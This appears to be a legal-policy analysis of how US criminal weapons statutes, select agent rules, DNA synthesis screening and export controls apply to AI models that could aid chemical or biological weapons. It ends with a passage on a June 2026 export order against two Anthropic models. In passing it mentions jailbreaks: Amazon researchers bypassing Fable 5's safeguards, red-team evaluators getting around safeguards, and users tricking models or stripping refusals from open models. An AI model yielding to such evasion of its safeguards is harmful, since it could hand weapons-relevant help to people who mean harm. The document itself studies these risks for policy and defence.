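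*Bond* would matter more if the government tried to use section 229 to regulate software generally. Combined with the literal definition of a chemical weapon, the phrase "assist, in any way, any person" could make it a federal crime for a chatbot company to help with any petty poisoning. After *Bond*, a court would probably require the user's own conduct to amount to chemical warfare in the ordinary sense before it considered the company's role. It might also be reluctant to read a criminal statute about weapons as creating a licensing system for AI. The federalism argument is weaker here, though, because selling access to a model nationwide is interstate commerce, unlike the local dispute in *Bond*.

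### A design model and a customer who misuses it

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a biological design model, which proposes proteins or genetic sequences with properties the user requests. Most customers develop drugs. The company acknowledges in its safety report that a skilled person could misuse the model, and outside scientists have said the same. One customer, posing as an academic, uses the model to help design a harmful agent, and nobody at the company notices him. He produces a small amount and plans to release it, but the FBI arrests him first.

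The customer has violated section 175(a). The company has not violated the parts about making or holding weapons, because neither model weights nor a design in a text file meets the Act's definitions. Those definitions cover microorganisms, infectious substances, toxins, and equipment specifically designed to spread them.

Section 175's own assistance clause does not apply if the customer acted alone, whatever the company knew. If he worked for a terrorist group, the company did help an organization in the everyday sense, and the case depends on what "knowingly" means. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew it was supplying designs and that this is enough. But the Supreme Court usually requires knowledge of each fact that makes the conduct criminal, as it did for a gun-possession law in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). On that approach, the company must have known that its help was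 going to a weapons project. The charge fails because the company's safety report shows only that it knew some customer might do this one day, and it had no reason to think that this customer was doing it.

The result is the same for a chemistry model under section 229, although more of the elements are met. A lone customer counts as "any person" and even a slight contribution is assistance "in any way", so only knowledge is missing. Section 842(p) also does not apply, because the company neither intended a crime of violence nor knew that this recipient intended one.

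*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) supports this analysis, although it was a civil case under a different statute. Nawras Alassaf died when an Islamic State gunman attacked an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said that the companies' algorithms recommended Islamic State content and that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms.

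The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack to help it succeed, and found only an "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" relationship with the group. Knowing generally that terrorists used their services did not connect the companies to this attack. In 2025 the Court took a similar view of Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of supplying dealers while knowing that some of those dealers broke the law.

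The design company's knowledge was similar to Twitter's, but its model produced the harmful design itself, whereas Twitter hosted what other people wrote. A court may therefore find it harder to call the company passive. *Taamneh* also left room for liability where a seller provides such "dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. The Court pointed to *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal medical need.

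A powerful biological design model without safeguards may be more like morphine than a social network. But the wholesaler in *Direct Sales* could see a particular buyer's suspicious orders, and the company in the example had seen nothing similar.

The company could be guilty on more specific facts, for example if the FBI had warned it that the account belonged to a terrorist group, or if an employee had read the customer's requests, understood them and left the account open. Deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), this requires a person to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that switched off its monitoring after a worrying alert about one customer would therefore be at risk of conviction, while one that had never monitored anyone would be much safer. This gives companies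 an unwelcome incentive not to monitor their customers at all.

If an automated filter flagged a customer's requests but no employee read the alert, a prosecutor would have to argue that the company knew what its software had recorded. Courts normally decide what a corporation knew by looking at what its employees knew, and it is uncertain whether they would also count an unread alert as the company's knowledge.

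Instead of prosecuting, the government could ask for an injunction under section 177 or section 229D, the civil provisions for biological and chemical weapons. The chemical provision also covers "preparation" for a prohibited act. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers the argument that creating or spreading a useful enough model could be preparation to assist chemical weapons development. But preparation suggests a planned offense, and a developer preparing an ordinary commercial release is not planning one. Suing over one model at a time would also be a poor substitute for a licensing system, which would need new regulations.

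Victims suing for negligence might have an easier time than prosecutors, because negligence depends on what precautions a reasonable company would have taken. But Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Future of Life Institute, say that existing law does not make clear whether developers are liable when others use their systems in an attack. They want Congress to impose strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would remove the need to prove what the company knew, but it would also make careful and careless developers equally liable.

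### Why the select agent rules stop at physical material

The Federal Select Agent Program is the part of biological law that most resembles licensing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs it for HHS, and the Department of Agriculture runs a parallel program for threats to animals and plants. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin must register, submit to inspection and keep detailed records, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. Someone who transfers a select agent to an unregistered recipient commits a crime if they knew or had "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient was unregistered. Reasonable cause is easier to prove than the knowledge that section 175 requires.

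The rules also cover some nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), including those that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Without this provision, a laboratory could avoid registration by holding a virus's genetic material instead of the virus. The rules cover only physical molecules, because the statute takes its definitions of "biological agent" and "toxin" from the weapons law, where both are material things. No one therefore has to register a digital sequence file or a model that can generate one.

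HHS could try to regulate more widely under the broad safeguards duty in the 2002 law. *Existing Authorities* cites a journal article arguing that this duty would let HHS require gene-synthesis companies to check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. It then considers the much bolder step of having HHS oversee AI models designed for work such as drug discovery and gene editing.

The argument is much stronger for synthesis companies than for AI models, because the companies make physical material that could become a listed agent, while a model supplies information that someone else must turn into an organism. A general-purpose model is even further from what the statute covers, and HHS lacks both the staff and the expertise to regulate one. The list would not help with a wholly new agent either, because the duty concerns access to agents that HHS has listed.

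Recent federal policy draws the same line between digital and physical work. In July 2026 the White House published a policy to stop research that could make pathogens more dangerous. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports that it applies to computer-based research that results in a prohibited biological agent. Purely computational work remains permissible unless it involves an "entity of concern", which chiefly means certain foreign institutions. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy relies on federal funding and acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research at all US entities (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2026).

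### DNA synthesis screening after the May 2025 order

Turning a digital sequence into an organism often requires buying synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it. The supplier screens the order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, then decides whether to fill it.

Federal guidance on screening was voluntary when it first appeared in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's AI order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR). It used the select agent list to help define a sequence of concern, according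 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A list of physical pathogens was thus used to screen digital orders, but only when someone asked a company to make the molecule.

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025, told agencies to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers did not know which rules to prepare for. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, October 2, 2026) warned that the existing standard was due to start covering sequences with dangerous functions on October 13, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The promised guidance on how to comply had not appeared.

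The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, summarizes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

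- screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A funding recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

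NSTM-6 is considerably stronger than the framework it replaced, under which suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. But it binds only people who take federal research money. Companies, private laboratories and individuals without that funding can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. The government has not tried to use HHS's power over select agents to make every supplier screen. If officials won't use that power on DNA suppliers, they are unlikely to use it on AI developers.

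NTI wants the sponsors of two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, to combine them into a law early in the next Congress. The combined bill would apply to all suppliers and direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year. Industry support is unusually strong. Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA business, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms that skip screening may win the orders that careful firms turn down.

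Screening could also give AI developers some of the knowledge that sections 175 and 229 require. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If investigators found that a suspicious buyer had been using an AI model, they could warn the developer about that customer. A developer that kept serving the customer after the warning would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

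### Chemical facilities and a lapsed program

Chemical weapons have no single checkpoint like DNA synthesis, because many hazardous chemicals have large industrial uses. The nearest federal equivalent was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program, which Congress authorized in 2006. Facilities holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report their holdings to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then identified the high-risk sites, which numbered roughly 3,200 in the program's last years. It required those sites to adopt security plans covering matters such as theft, access and cyberattack, and to vet staff against the government's terrorist watch list.

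The statute expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and efforts to revive it over the next two years failed. After the lapse, the department could no longer require security plans, inspect sites under the program or check staff names for facilities. Facilities could still follow the old standards voluntarily, and other chemical safety laws still applied.

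The program never covered software, and its powers would not have let the department question an AI developer. It is relevant to AI because someone who gets useful instructions from a model still needs the chemicals, and the program made theft from the largest stocks harder. It did less to stop a buyer who ordered small amounts from ordinary retailers.

### Regulating the materials or the model

*Hyperdimensional*, a policy newsletter, argued in early 2024 for concentrating regulation on physical steps. It said software spreads like knowledge, so the government could stop every malicious person from using a dangerous model only by removing models, datasets and tools from the internet. Some specialized biological models are also cheap to build. The newsletter's example, a model for designing messenger RNA, cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. Laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA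 come from fewer suppliers, and the government can regulate them without restricting what people read or publish.

Screening also works whichever model the customer used, including a foreign model or an open one modified to remove its refusals. An open letter of June 3, 2026, called for mandatory screening, according to the biotechnology magazine *GEN*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Screening costs AI companies almost nothing, which may help explain their support.

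Critics reply that the new policy leaves gaps in screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several of their views from *Science* magazine's interviews with biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that a buyer could divide a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money for all its new duties.

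AI may also weaken the screening itself. Gammack warns that software comparing orders with known pathogens becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. The shift toward judging sequences by function is meant to address this problem, but screeners must then predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

Chaudhry and Klein support checks on synthesis customers, but they also want developers to test models for chemical weapons risks before launch and to restrict the release of weights for models that could help to discover dangerous toxins. Their argument is most persuasive for chemistry, because a model may suggest a toxic compound that is on no government list, and there is no equivalent of DNA screening between designing the compound and making it. For biology, screening has a stronger legal basis than regulating models and catches more kinds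 of user. But it justifies requiring less of model developers only if nearly all suppliers take part, and the law does not currently oblige them to.

Foreign supply is the hardest gap to close. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and customers refused by an American company could try one in a more permissive country. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could, without a treaty, persuade foreign suppliers to screen. NSTM-6 uses only part of that leverage, because a foreign company that doesn't screen can still sell to any American buyer who has no federal grant.

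## Export controls: how a model, its weights or its answers can need a license

The criminal laws on biological and chemical weapons rarely apply to AI developers, because they require the developer to know what a particular customer is doing. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply without that knowledge. For an item on the government's control list, the license requirement usually depends on what the item is and where it is going, and the government can impose a requirement on an unlisted item by letter. The EAR nevertheless do not restrict most AI models, because the control list has no entry for a general-purpose model.

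### The order of questions

Under the scope rules in BIS's *Part 734*, exporters first determine whether the EAR apply. They then work through the rest of this list.

1. Is it an item subject to the EAR? Nearly everything located in the United States is, and so is nearly everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made goods are too, because they contain enough controlled American content or because someone made them with certain American technology. Published information is outside the EAR. So is anything that another agency exclusively controls, such as reactor technology under the Energy Department's Part 810.
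2. Is it on the Commerce Control List? The list covers more than 3,000 items. BIS gives the label "EAR99" to anything that is subject to the EAR but not listed.
3. Where is it going? A listed item may need a license for one country and not for another. EAR99 items can go to most countries without a license, but not to embargoed ones such as Cuba and North Korea.
4. Who will use it? BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organizations that cannot receive specified items without a license.
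5. What will they use it for? The catch-all controls apply here, even to EAR99 items.

If an item is not subject to the EAR, the regulations almost never require a license. The main exception is the rule on Americans who personally support a weapons program, which applies to their conduct regardless of the items they use.

Few entries on the list mention AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found one for "neural computers" and another for a narrow type of software that trains neural networks to analyze aerial and satellite images. A large language model fits neither, so its weights are presumably EAR99.

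### What the terms mean

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Commodities, software and technology | A chip, a program or a design document |
| Technology | Information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and for some related work | A method for producing a listed pathogen |
| Export | "An actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner | Uploading weights to a customer's server abroad |
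| Release | Inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it | Explaining a controlled method in a meeting |
| Deemed export | Sharing technology or source code, but not object code, with a foreign person who is inside the country | Giving a controlled method to a foreign employee |

A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to them.

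Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a machine runs. Model weights are not quite either. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can read them as instructions for making something. BIS classified weights as technology when it briefly put them on the control list in 2025. That entry is no longer on the list, and the definitions do not specify whether unlisted weights are technology or software. The classification affects foreign employees, because giving them object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

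Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology or software abroad, or storing it on servers there, is also not an export if the company encrypts it from end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who shares the password or decryption key knowing that this will cause an unauthorized release needs the same authorization as they would to share the contents.

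### Published information and open-weight models

The exclusion for published material covers unclassified technology as well as software, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Putting a file in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or posting it on a public website counts as publishing it, as long as people are free to pass it on.

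A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the EAR. Oddly, it would need a license to send them privately to a laboratory in North Korea, but not to post them publicly where that laboratory can download them.

The exclusion covers only unclassified material, so it would not protect weights that contained Restricted Data. A developer that vets each person who wants to download a model, or forbids them to pass on copies, has not clearly published it, even if it calls the model open. A related exclusion for fundamental research protects results that researchers intend to publish, but it stops applying when a company decides to keep the results proprietary, as developers of closed models do with their weights.

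BIS has also made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make certain firearms, both of which remain subject to the EAR after publication. In both cases BIS was concerned about what a file does when someone runs it, and it could make the same argument about the weights of a dangerous model. BIS could probably add an exception for weights without a new statute, but the developer would have a First Amendment argument against it.

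### The weapons catch-all controls

The catch-all controls are in three sections of the EAR, which differ in the weapons and countries they cover.

- Section 744.2 covers nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international safeguards, and sensitive parts of the fuel cycle such as enrichment. It exempts a list of friendly countries.
- Section 744.3 covers missiles and drones. For some countries it applies to any system with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and it covers systems of any range that are meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
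- Section 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world. It also covers complete plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors, except in the countries of the Australia Group, which coordinate their export rules on chemical and biological materials.

None of these sections mentions radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material is not a nuclear explosive, so a supplier who knowingly helped someone build one might be outside all three.

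All three sections depend on what the exporter knows. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that the export is for a forbidden use. Exporters who deliberately avoid learning the facts count as knowing them. BIS publishes a list of red flags, such as a customer who is evasive about what a product is for, and expects exporters to resolve any they notice before going ahead. An exporter who sees no red flags has no general duty to investigate every customer. A company that serves millions of people through an automated system will see very few red flags unless it has built the system to look for them.

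No license exception applies to section 744.4. According to BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, officials refuse a license if the export would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. For an AI model, this is close to asking about uplift. Officials would have to compare what the recipient could do with and without the model, and the regulation does not tell them how.

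### Support by US persons

Section 744.6 controls what "US persons" do as well as what they send. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone in the country. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bans unlicensed support for chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, but limits the nuclear and missile provisions to certain countries.

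This rule can apply even where the exclusion for published material would prevent control. CSET points out that the rule covers Americans' activities even if the software they use is open source or entirely foreign. An American engineer who helped a foreign biological weapons program adapt a free model would need a license, even though the model itself would still be outside the EAR. BIS would refuse the license if the help made a material contribution.

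Support includes any service "you know may assist or benefit" weapons work, which could be read very broadly. Suppose a developer states in its own safety report that its model may help somebody make a biological weapon. Read literally, the rule would require the developer to get a license to sell subscriptions to the public at all, because selling them is a service that it knows may assist weapons work. The same reading would apply to search engines and to companies that sell chemistry courses. A more natural reading is that "may" refers to how much the help achieves, and that the provider must know of an actual weapons effort. The regulation's examples, which include financing, freight forwarding and negotiating, all suggest dealings with an identifiable party. But a cautious company lawyer would notice that the text does not rule out the broad reading.

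### How a letter replaces knowledge

An is-informed letter removes the need to show what the exporter knew. Under section 744.4, BIS may tell a company that an export needs a license because it poses an "unacceptable risk" of use in chemical or biological weapons, or of diversion to them. The company then needs a license even if it knows nothing against the customer and disagrees with BIS about the risk. Officials can give the notice orally if a senior official signs a written version within two working days. Companies that receive no notice must still obey the ordinary rule about knowledge.

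*Existing Authorities* gives an example from AI hardware. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent the chip designer Nvidia a letter requiring a license for exports of certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, because of a risk of military use. The letter controlled these exports while BIS prepared the industry-wide rules on advanced chips that it issued that October. BIS still uses this technique. Its November 2026 rule on data centers includes both a knowledge test and a power to notify companies individually, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

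The wording of each section limits how BIS can use a letter. A letter under section 744.4 must concern a specific export, or specified items going "to a certain end-user". That wording fits a shipment to a suspect laboratory, but does not obviously fit an order covering every foreign user of a chatbot, since most of those users have no connection with weapons and BIS could not name them.

Section 744.6 gives BIS broader power, because BIS need only tell a US person by letter that an activity "could involve" support for a listed weapons use. BIS can also use this power through a public rule, as it did in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping advanced chip factories in China. CSET observes that this rule put chipmaking on the same legal footing as weapons of mass destruction. The section also covers foreign military intelligence, the subject of the laws Commerce cited in its June 2026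 letter to Anthropic.

### Section 4817 and the list entry for model weights

Another way to control a model is to put it on the list. Under ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817), the President must run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. The public must have a chance to comment.

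Commerce then sets controls on the technologies it has identified. At a minimum, it must require a license to export them to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department proposes the same controls to other countries through the international export-control groups. If a group has not adopted a control after three years, the government may reconsider whether the United States should keep that control on its own.

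In October 2021, BIS used section 4817 to control software for certain machines that assemble genetic material from digital sequences. That control was easy to define because the software runs a particular kind of machine, and the Australia Group had agreed to it. General-purpose AI is harder to describe in a list entry. Section 4817 also does not oblige Commerce to require licenses for sales of a finished product that a company generally makes available to its customers, and a chatbot subscription seems to fit that description. The section is therefore more useful for controlling the weights of an unreleased model than for controlling public access to a released one.

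BIS can also add entries under its general powers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091, under computer technology, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion). It excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open model, because controlling them would have achieved little.

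The license requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions that favored companies from allied countries. It extended to weights trained abroad on certain advanced chips subject to the EAR, and to later versions modified by further training. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also made it a red flag for a cloud company to help certain foreign-headquartered businesses train a model of this size.

A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used before it tests the model, but the threshold is a poor measure of CBRN risk. A specialized biological model can take so little computing to train that it falls far below the threshold, while a very large model might be no use to a weapon maker. BIS chose the threshold to keep rivals from getting the most capable general systems, and the official reason for control was regional stability.

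No developer ever had to apply for a license under 4E091. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives May 15, 2025, as the main compliance date. Shortly before then, the head of BIS told enforcement staff to disregard the rule, the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

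### Weights sent to a foreign laboratory

Suppose an American developer agrees to send the weights of a closed, general-purpose model to a virology laboratory abroad. The file is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR, and sending it abroad is an export. Now that 4E091 is gone, the weights are presumably EAR99. If the laboratory is neither in an embargoed country nor on the Entity List, the developer needs no license unless it knows of a forbidden use.

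Now suppose the laboratory asks for a version without safeguards on pathogen questions, gives a delivery address at a military institute, and will not describe the project. The developer can probably go ahead if the laboratory then shows that it is developing a vaccine and that the institute is a public hospital. But if the developer sends the file without asking about these red flags, a court could find that it deliberately avoided learning the facts.

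BIS might have intelligence about the laboratory that the developer lacks. It could then send the developer an is-informed letter naming the laboratory, and the developer would need a license from that moment. Congress and BIS designed the system for this situation, in which the file is identifiable, the recipient is known and officials can intervene before the transfer.

The controls are much harder to enforce after the transfer. American weights remain subject to the EAR abroad, so the laboratory would need a license to pass them to a weapons institute, even one in the same country. But it can copy the file in private, and BIS would have no practical way to find out.

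### Weights shown to a foreign employee in San Francisco

A Brazilian engineer on a work visa joins the developer's San Francisco office and gets access to the same weights. Viewing part of the file on a screen probably reveals nothing, because a person can't interpret the numbers. Giving the engineer a working copy is a deemed export to Brazil if weights are technology, but is not an export if they are object code. Neither case would require a license, because the weights are EAR99 and Brazil is not under embargo.

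The classification would matter if BIS restored a list entry, or if the weights contained technology that is already on the list. A biotechnology company might train a model on its own unpublished methods for producing a listed pathogen. If the model could reproduce those methods, the company would have to consider whether giving an employee the weights also released the methods. Restricted Data in weights raises a similar problem. A Canadian employee would usually need no license, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, but a Brazilian employee might.

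The engineer is a foreign person under the deemed export rules, but while she is in the United States she is also a US person under section 744.6, so the ban on supporting weapons programs applies to her too. Flying to São Paulo with the weights on her laptop would be an ordinary export, and it would no longer matter whether the weights were object code.

### An answer that contains controlled biological technology

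In the hardest case, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but a user in another country asks a question and the model replies with an accurate, unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen. That answer may be controlled information regardless of the model's status. This issue is separate from whether access to a model is itself an export, which became actively disputed with the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

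Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a computer produced it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items, define "technical data" the same way. The ITAR also cover biological agents designed or modified for military use.

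The argument also requires an exporter, which the EAR defines as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items". The user receives the information, so the most plausible exporter is the company that runs the model and gave the user access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove fault, and the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. This is a much greater risk than the company faces under the catch-all controls or the criminal statutes, which depend on what it knew.

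The company would reply that its model learned from public sources. *Just Security* accepts that this puts many answers outside the rules, but not all of them. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, as the government said Howard Morland had done in his article on the hydrogen bomb. Some training material may not count as public under the ITAR, which recognize fewer forms of publication than the EAR do, and sending an answer to one person does not publish it.

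The EAR treat information as published if any individual can get it through an unrestricted subscription. A company might argue that its model's answers meet this test because any subscriber who asked the same question would get the same answer. But the answer may not exist until someone asks for it, and another user may get a different one. Companies that block users in some countries would also struggle to call their subscriptions unrestricted.

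The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, worked with an ITAR specialist to question models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category, even though the institute asked plain questions and did not try to defeat any safeguards. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. This matters legally because a method that does not work is hardly "necessary" for producing anything. The institute also kept the categories secret, so readers can conclude little about biology in particular from its findings.

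*Just Security* also explains that the rules fit AI models badly because they assume that someone sends known information to a known recipient and can get advice first. An expert can take hours to classify one technical document, but a model answers in seconds. The result also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can hide. An answer that needs no license for a Canadian in Canada may need one for a South African in the United States, and the rules may prohibit it for a Russian in Russia. A developer could make its model refuse every question on a controlled subject, but the two sets of rules cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing that the model would be much less useful to legitimate users, and customers might move to Chinese models.

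These objections are about whether companies can comply, not whether the law applies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance telling cloud companies that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. A model that sends a user a controlled method does transmit technology, so that guidance gives the developer little protection. On the text alone, *Just Security* has the better argument for answers that are accurate, unpublished and on a listed subject.

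The compliance problem is also smaller for biological weapons than for export controls in general. The technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins is fairly narrow, and leading developers already try to block the most dangerous questions about it. A *Just Security* article recommends that regulators demand the most from companies on the most sensitive subjects and not expect perfect filtering. This policy would miss open-weight models, because the developer doesn't transmit the answers when a user runs published weights on their own computer. When the article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

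### The burden on biosecurity evaluations

The rules also restrict some of the specialists developers hire to find out whether a model could help with each stage of making a biological weapon. These specialists write test questions, try to get around the model's safeguards and record what it reveals. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), Bloomfield and two Law Reform Institute staff, Khawam and Schnabel, point out that many of the best specialists are Canadian, British or European.

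A test question, an answer or a report of the results may contain controlled information. Sharing that information with a foreign colleague is an export, even if both people are in the same American office. Test results are usually confidential, so the exclusion for published information does not help. A license can take a month or more, while developers under competitive pressure try to finish testing in weeks. Developers can delay the release, leave out foreign experts, or take the legal risk. The same problem may arise when foreign employees use an unreleased model in their ordinary work, because its safeguards may be incomplete. For these employees, *Just Security* recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use to record and limit access to controlled information.

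The ITAR are much stricter than the EAR. Under the EAR, much biological technology can be shared without a license with nationals of Australia Group countries, who include most of the Canadian, British and European experts. BIS can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. The ITAR require approval for nearly every foreign person, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The most serious delays therefore affect tests involving military agents and experts from countries outside the Australia Group.

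American testers worry instead that if they get a model to describe steps toward a biological weapon, they might seem to have "assisted" in designing one under section 744.6. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this should not count, because testing a model to prevent misuse is not weapons work. That is surely the better reading, but people who face possible prison sentences may want BIS to say so. The version of section 744.6 in force in August 2026 had no exception for AI testing.

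In a submission to the White House on October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked for a general authorization that would let AI companies test for CBRN risks without applying for individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower solution. BIS and the State Department would first issue guidance confirming that genuine evaluations do not violate section 744.6, explaining which licenses to use, and guaranteeing response times. The agencies would then create exceptions for approved organizations that work with experts from low-risk countries. Those organizations would have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

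The narrower proposal is easier to defend, because a general authorization could let a company share dangerous findings widely by calling it testing. The government would give up almost nothing by issuing the guidance on section 744.6, since nobody seriously argues that safety testing supports a weapons program. But these two agencies cannot solve the problem for tests on nuclear topics, because the Energy Department controls Restricted Data and assistance under Part 810. It would have to provide its own authorization.

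Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep some legal pressure on developers. A developer may be responsible for an export if its released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, which is a reason to test thoroughly before release. An exception for evaluators would preserve this incentive as long as it covered only the testing and left the developer liable for the released model's answers to users.

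## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

Before June 2026, the government's export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign use of two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons, but the episode is the best available guide to what they might do if they concluded that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

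### From release to withdrawal

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April with a limited group of companies and institutions, and warned that the model's ability to find security flaws made it too risky to distribute more widely. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

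An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On the record, Anthropic has said only that the government took part in the testing.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with officials himself.

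Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times. The order took effect immediately and had no end date. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

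Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15.

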